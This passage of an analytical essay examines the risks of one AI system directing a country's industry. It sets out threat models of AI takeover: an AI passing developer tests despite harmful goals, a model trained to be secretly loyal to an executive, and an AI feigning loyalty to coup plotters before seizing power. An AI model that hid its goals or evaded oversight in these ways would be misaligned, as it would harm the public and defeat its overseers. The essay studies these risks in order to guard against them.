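| Weapons | It can arm robots | They need few soldiers, or none | Every army unit may have the same faulty equipment |
| Repair | It no longer depends on human technicians | A technicians' strike can't stop them | Nobody outside has the parts or skills to fix what broke |
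| Supplies | It can reward people who cooperate | They can withhold food or medicine from opponents | One bad forecast can leave everyone short |

### A system with goals of its own

An AI could seek power even if nobody gave it a wish to rule. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explains that an AI that can set its own subgoals may discover that money and power help with almost any goal. For example, a system told to maximise pump output might try to secure its steel by taking over the mills, and then the power stations that supply them.

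Control of production matters because an AI needs machines to survive. If a tenth of its computers failed every year and nobody replaced them, it would lose half of them in less than seven years. Whatever its goals are, it therefore needs people to keep making chips and electricity. If it ran the chip factories, the power stations and the robots that repair both, it would no longer need people. That would be hard to achieve inside one country. In early 2025, according to Carvalho, a single Taiwanese company made 92 per cent of the world's advanced processors, and the most advanced chip-printing machines came only from ASML.

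A disaster would take four steps. The AI would need a goal that seriously conflicts with people's interests, and it would have to pass its developers' tests despite having that goal. It would then have to gain control of what it needs to survive without people, and overcome anyone who resisted. If each step had a 30 per cent chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all four would be 0.8 per cent. If the AI already ran most of industry, the chance of the third step might be 90 per cent and of the fourth 60 per cent. The chance of all four would then be 4.9 per cent, six times as high, although the AI would be no more likely to have a harmful goal. These figures are invented, but they show why the same fault is more dangerous in an orchestrating system than in an AI that schedules one factory.

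### Commanders who no longer need soldiers

An AI that reliably follows orders is less likely to pursue goals of its own, but it may be more useful to someone planning a coup. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can refuse to enforce an order, and workers can strike, but AI loyal to one person could replace all of them.

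A single orchestrating system would also make a coup plot easier to hide, because fewer people would have to know about it. If 1,000 people have to know in advance and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about one in 23,000. If only ten people have to know, the chance is about 90 per cent.

Whoever controls the factories could also use them to make weapons. At present, it is hard to build a private army in secret, because it takes many people a long time. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI company replaces all its employees, raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge network of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones and uses the drones against senior officials. Before that order, an inspector might have found only ordinary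 goods in the factories.

The drones would not have to defeat a whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some took only a few battalions because the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. But the attack would work only if the AI obeyed an illegal order, the factories had the right materials and a working design, and nobody else had AI good enough to detect or stop it. Forethought also assumes AI that surpasses top experts in fields such as weapons design and hacking, and the drone scenario needs robots that can do factory work without people. Since 2025, AI has come closer to surpassing top experts in hacking than robots have to doing factory work without people.

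Someone could control automated factories without owning them. An executive at an AI developer could have its AI researchers train the next model to be secretly loyal to that executive, and that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors. If a company rented the model to run its factories, the executive could control them. In 2025 developers could already train models to deceive users about their intentions, though the deception was basic and easy to discover.

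Plotters could also misjudge their AI's loyalty. Forethought points out that an AI that only pretends to be loyal might help a coup succeed and then take power from the plotters. Removing human checks to prepare for a coup would make the AI's takeover easier.

### Rulers who no longer need workers

Control of industry could also turn into control of government without a coup. Carvalho describes an unlikely but catastrophic outcome of this kind, an "AI black hole". In this scenario, governments want growth and fear falling behind foreign rivals, so they exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, and help finance the companies. The companies use this cheap capital to buy power suppliers, chipmakers and businesses that use AI. They can also raise prices for firms that have reorganised around their models and can no longer manage without them.

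A company that ran a country's industry would gain political power partly through the taxes it paid. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, including $50 billion from taxes on work and $10 billion from this company. If automation cuts the taxes on work to $10 billion and the company makes up the difference, it will pay $50 billion, or half the budget. By threatening to move abroad, it could then put funding for schools and hospitals at risk. Carvalho expects AI companies in this position to gain a large say in what governments fund. They could also withhold AI from opponents or from a whole country, which would have the effect of a general strike wherever AI did most of the work.

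This argument depends on a few companies having AI that others can't match. Carvalho thought cheap, widely available AI had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model in January 2025. Open-weight models have since stayed within months of the best closed ones. These models weaken the position of AI suppliers, but they protect people less from a company that owns the factories, because a rival that downloads a model would still need factories of its own. Carvalho also notes that when the underlying technology is cheap, the profits may go to those who apply it. Google and Amazon gained more from the internet than the companies that supplied its equipment. A system that ran industry would likewise be an application of AI.

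In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) ask how such rulers would treat everybody else. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect people to lose leverage once nobody needs their work. They compare this to the resource curse, in which governments that live off oil or minerals need less tax from their people and often neglect them. For example, a government that taxed automated companies instead of workers might stop paying for schools, even if parents still preferred human teachers.

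Not all oil states neglect their people, however. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers' policies reflect the threats they see to their own hold on power.

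If Drago and Laine are right, automation is worse for citizens than oil wealth, because an oil state still needs human police and soldiers, who might change sides. But Norway gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil and has not neglected its citizens. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, so voters could remove a government that kept the money for itself. Drago and Laine are right that governments would have an incentive to neglect citizens, but less convincing when they treat neglect as the default. Whether it happens depends largely on whether elections still work when industry stops needing workers.

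None of this strictly requires an orchestrating system, since 100 owners of automated factories wouldn't need workers either. But 100 owners often want different things from the government, and if one refuses to supply a town, the town can try another.

### A mistake with no other producer

An orchestrating system could cause a disaster even if its goals and its commanders were good. Suppose it switches all 100 of a country's pump factories to a cheaper rubber seal that passes a three-month test but cracks after a year. The country then needs 1,000 replacement pumps a month and has 3,000 in stock. Getting pumps with a new seal into production takes nine months, by which time the country is 6,000 pumps short.

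Now suppose that independent factories, which still use the old seal, have been making a fifth of the pumps. They supply 200 a month for three months and then, by adding shifts, 400 a month for the other six. Those 3,000 pumps halve the shortage and might cover waterworks and hospitals if they get pumps first. If the independent factories charged $110 a pump instead of $100, keeping them would add 2 per cent to the country's pump bill.

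A pump shortage would become a catastrophe only if the fault behind it stayed hidden until it was nearly everywhere, affected something people can't do without, and outlasted stocks and imports. The disruption would also have to spread to other industries. For instance, if power stations shut down because they lacked cooling pumps, the pump factories might have no electricity to make more.

Forethought gives a military example of the same weakness. If one developer's AI designed most of a country's weapons and reused its software, a few security flaws could let an attacker take over most of them. Separately owned factories that rent the same model have a milder version of this problem, since their owners can still choose different seals.

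### What a centre could prevent

An orchestrating system would remove some of the pressures that make competition dangerous. In the earlier example, each of the 100 pump makers had a reason to drop its checks on waste, because dropping them saved the firm $1 million a year, although it caused $5 million of damage across the industry. A single owner of all the factories would keep the checks, because dropping them would save $100 million but cause the owner $500 million of damage. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make the general point that separate units may ignore their effects on one another, while a centre that directs them all can take those effects into account.

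But a single owner has a reason to count only the costs it bears. If the waste instead ruined $500 million worth of fishing downstream, the owner would gain $100 million by dropping the checks. It would also have more money than any separate pump maker to fight the fishermen in court.

A single orchestrating system could also test an update for a month without losing customers to a rival that had skipped the test. Competition may push AI developers to take more risks, which Carvalho lists among the reasons a government might restrict it. But a single system would remove this pressure only within the industry it controls. If two hostile countries each had one, they might race harder than their separate firms did, because each government could direct its whole industry towards winning.

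A single system would be easier to inspect in some ways, because a regulator could examine one model and one set of records instead of 100. But the regulator would have no other firms' records to compare them with. When one independent factory uses twice as much steel per pump as another, an inspector knows to ask why.

### Who could reach the switch?

The simplest safety argument for a single orchestrating system is that people could stop it in one place. This only helps if someone independent of the system can shut it down. A regulator might have the power to order a shutdown while the system runs the telephone network that carries the order and the power station that supplies the regulator's office. The regulator would then need separate communications and electricity, and a physical way to disconnect the computers.

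An off switch that only the owner can use protects nobody from the owner, and a president with the only switch could threaten the whole country's supplies. One solution is to divide control of the switch among, say, a court, a parliamentary committee and a regulator. The table assumes that each body has a 10 per cent chance of being unable or unwilling to act when it should, and a 1 per cent chance a year of trying to stop the system without good reason.

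| Who must agree to a shutdown | Chance that a necessary shutdown fails | Yearly chance of an unjustified shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 0.1% | 3% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three | 27% | One in a million |

Requiring any two of the three bodies looks like a good compromise, as long as they fail independently. But a coup might disable all three at once, or they might all rely on the same AI for advice, possibly even the one they are supposed to stop.

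Society would then have to survive the shutdown. If a country has food and spare parts for 30 days but needs 45 to restart its industry by hand, its government would use the switch only to avoid something worse than 15 days without supplies. Engineers could divide the system into ten regions that can each run alone, so that the government could stop one at a time. But that would be close to having ten separate systems, and the country would lose some of the savings that made a single one attractive.

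### The dispute of November 2026

Leaders of AI companies have begun to argue publicly about how much control people should ever give up. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. On this view, refusing would be irrational or even unethical once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the cars are safer than human drivers.

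Rivals objected, though without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will". He wrote that people should not give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for the sake of efficiency or security. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that he too called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", but had a "mixed" view of letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer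 drug. He accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its report.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Mills quotes him as saying in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI where lives and safety are at stake. In a 2024 essay, he described an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans". That comes close to an orchestrating system for a whole economy, although he offered it as one possibility and said the AI's judgements could come from human values. He has said that people will often want "to stay in charge", even if they make worse decisions.

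The companies have commercial reasons to attack each other, and all of them sell AI that takes over more and more work. Dean Ball, who heads "strategic futures" at OpenAI, thinks there is a "silent consensus" across the industry that AI will sideline humans, "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). An unnamed developer at a large AI company was similarly resigned, telling Teslo, "I cannot see any other option for where humanity will go" (*Handing over humanity*, 2026). These are insiders' impressions, and nobody seems to have surveyed AI companies' staff on the question.

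Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is reasonable for a car but hard to apply to an orchestrating system. Choosing which towns lose electricity in a shortage is a political decision, and an AI told to run the power grid from end to end would make it as part of its task. The comparison with self-driving cars is also hard to apply, because millions of trips show whether a car is safer than a human driver, but a country has only one economy and can't let an orchestrating system fail repeatedly to learn how often it fails.

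### Keeping control divided

Merger control is the most direct way to keep ownership dispersed. Carvalho proposes that competition policy should aim to limit the accumulation of economic control instead of focusing on consumer welfare. Suppose a pump maker wants to buy a steelmaker, a lift maker and a power company, and its AI would cut all their prices by 5 per cent. Regulators who looked only at prices would probably allow it, while those who looked at control might block it, and customers would then miss out on the lower prices.

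Regulators would also have to look beyond ownership. A standard measure of concentration adds up the squares of firms' market shares in per cent. For 100 pump makers of equal size with different owners, it is 100. If 60 of them let one scheduling system set their output, and regulators count those 60 as one firm, it rises to 60² + 40, or 3,640. Under merger law that counted only owners, it would stay at 100. Such a law would also not cover a company that grew by building its own factories, so regulators would need the power to break up companies as well as to block purchases.

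A country that wants the benefits of central direction could still separate ownership, operation and audit. One company might own the pump factories, another might run them under a five-year contract, and inspectors chosen and paid by a regulator might check both. An owner who wanted to make weapons would then need the operator's help and the inspectors' silence. For AI developers, Forethought recommends independent auditors with full access to a model's internal workings, its training data and, ideally, its training code. It also recommends that armed forces use AI from several developers. Auditors may still miss a secret loyalty in a model if the company they inspect has much better AI than they do. Separation also protects less if the owner, the operator and the inspectors all use the same model.

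Wider access to AI would help the inspectors and might help new pump makers get started. Drago and Laine want AI that makes ordinary people more capable instead of replacing them, and later AI that answers to each individual user. Forethought would share planning and general intellectual abilities widely but keep powerful hacking and weapons design under supervision, because giving them to everybody would create new dangers. But access to AI is a limited remedy for concentrated production, because a town with an excellent AI and no factory could work out how to make a pump without being able to build it.

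Public control would take the system away from private owners, but Forethought also counts heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to attempt a coup. It advises governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks. The same caution seems sensible for industry. If a government did run an orchestrating system, no official should be able to direct it alone, and parliament should be able to inspect it. Carvalho also suggests choosing some legislators at random from the population. A company would find it harder to build ties with them in advance, though it could still lobby them once in office.

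Public ownership would not prevent mistakes either. A ministry's AI could choose the wrong rubber for every pump as easily as a company's could, so the country would still need some pump makers that the ministry did not run.
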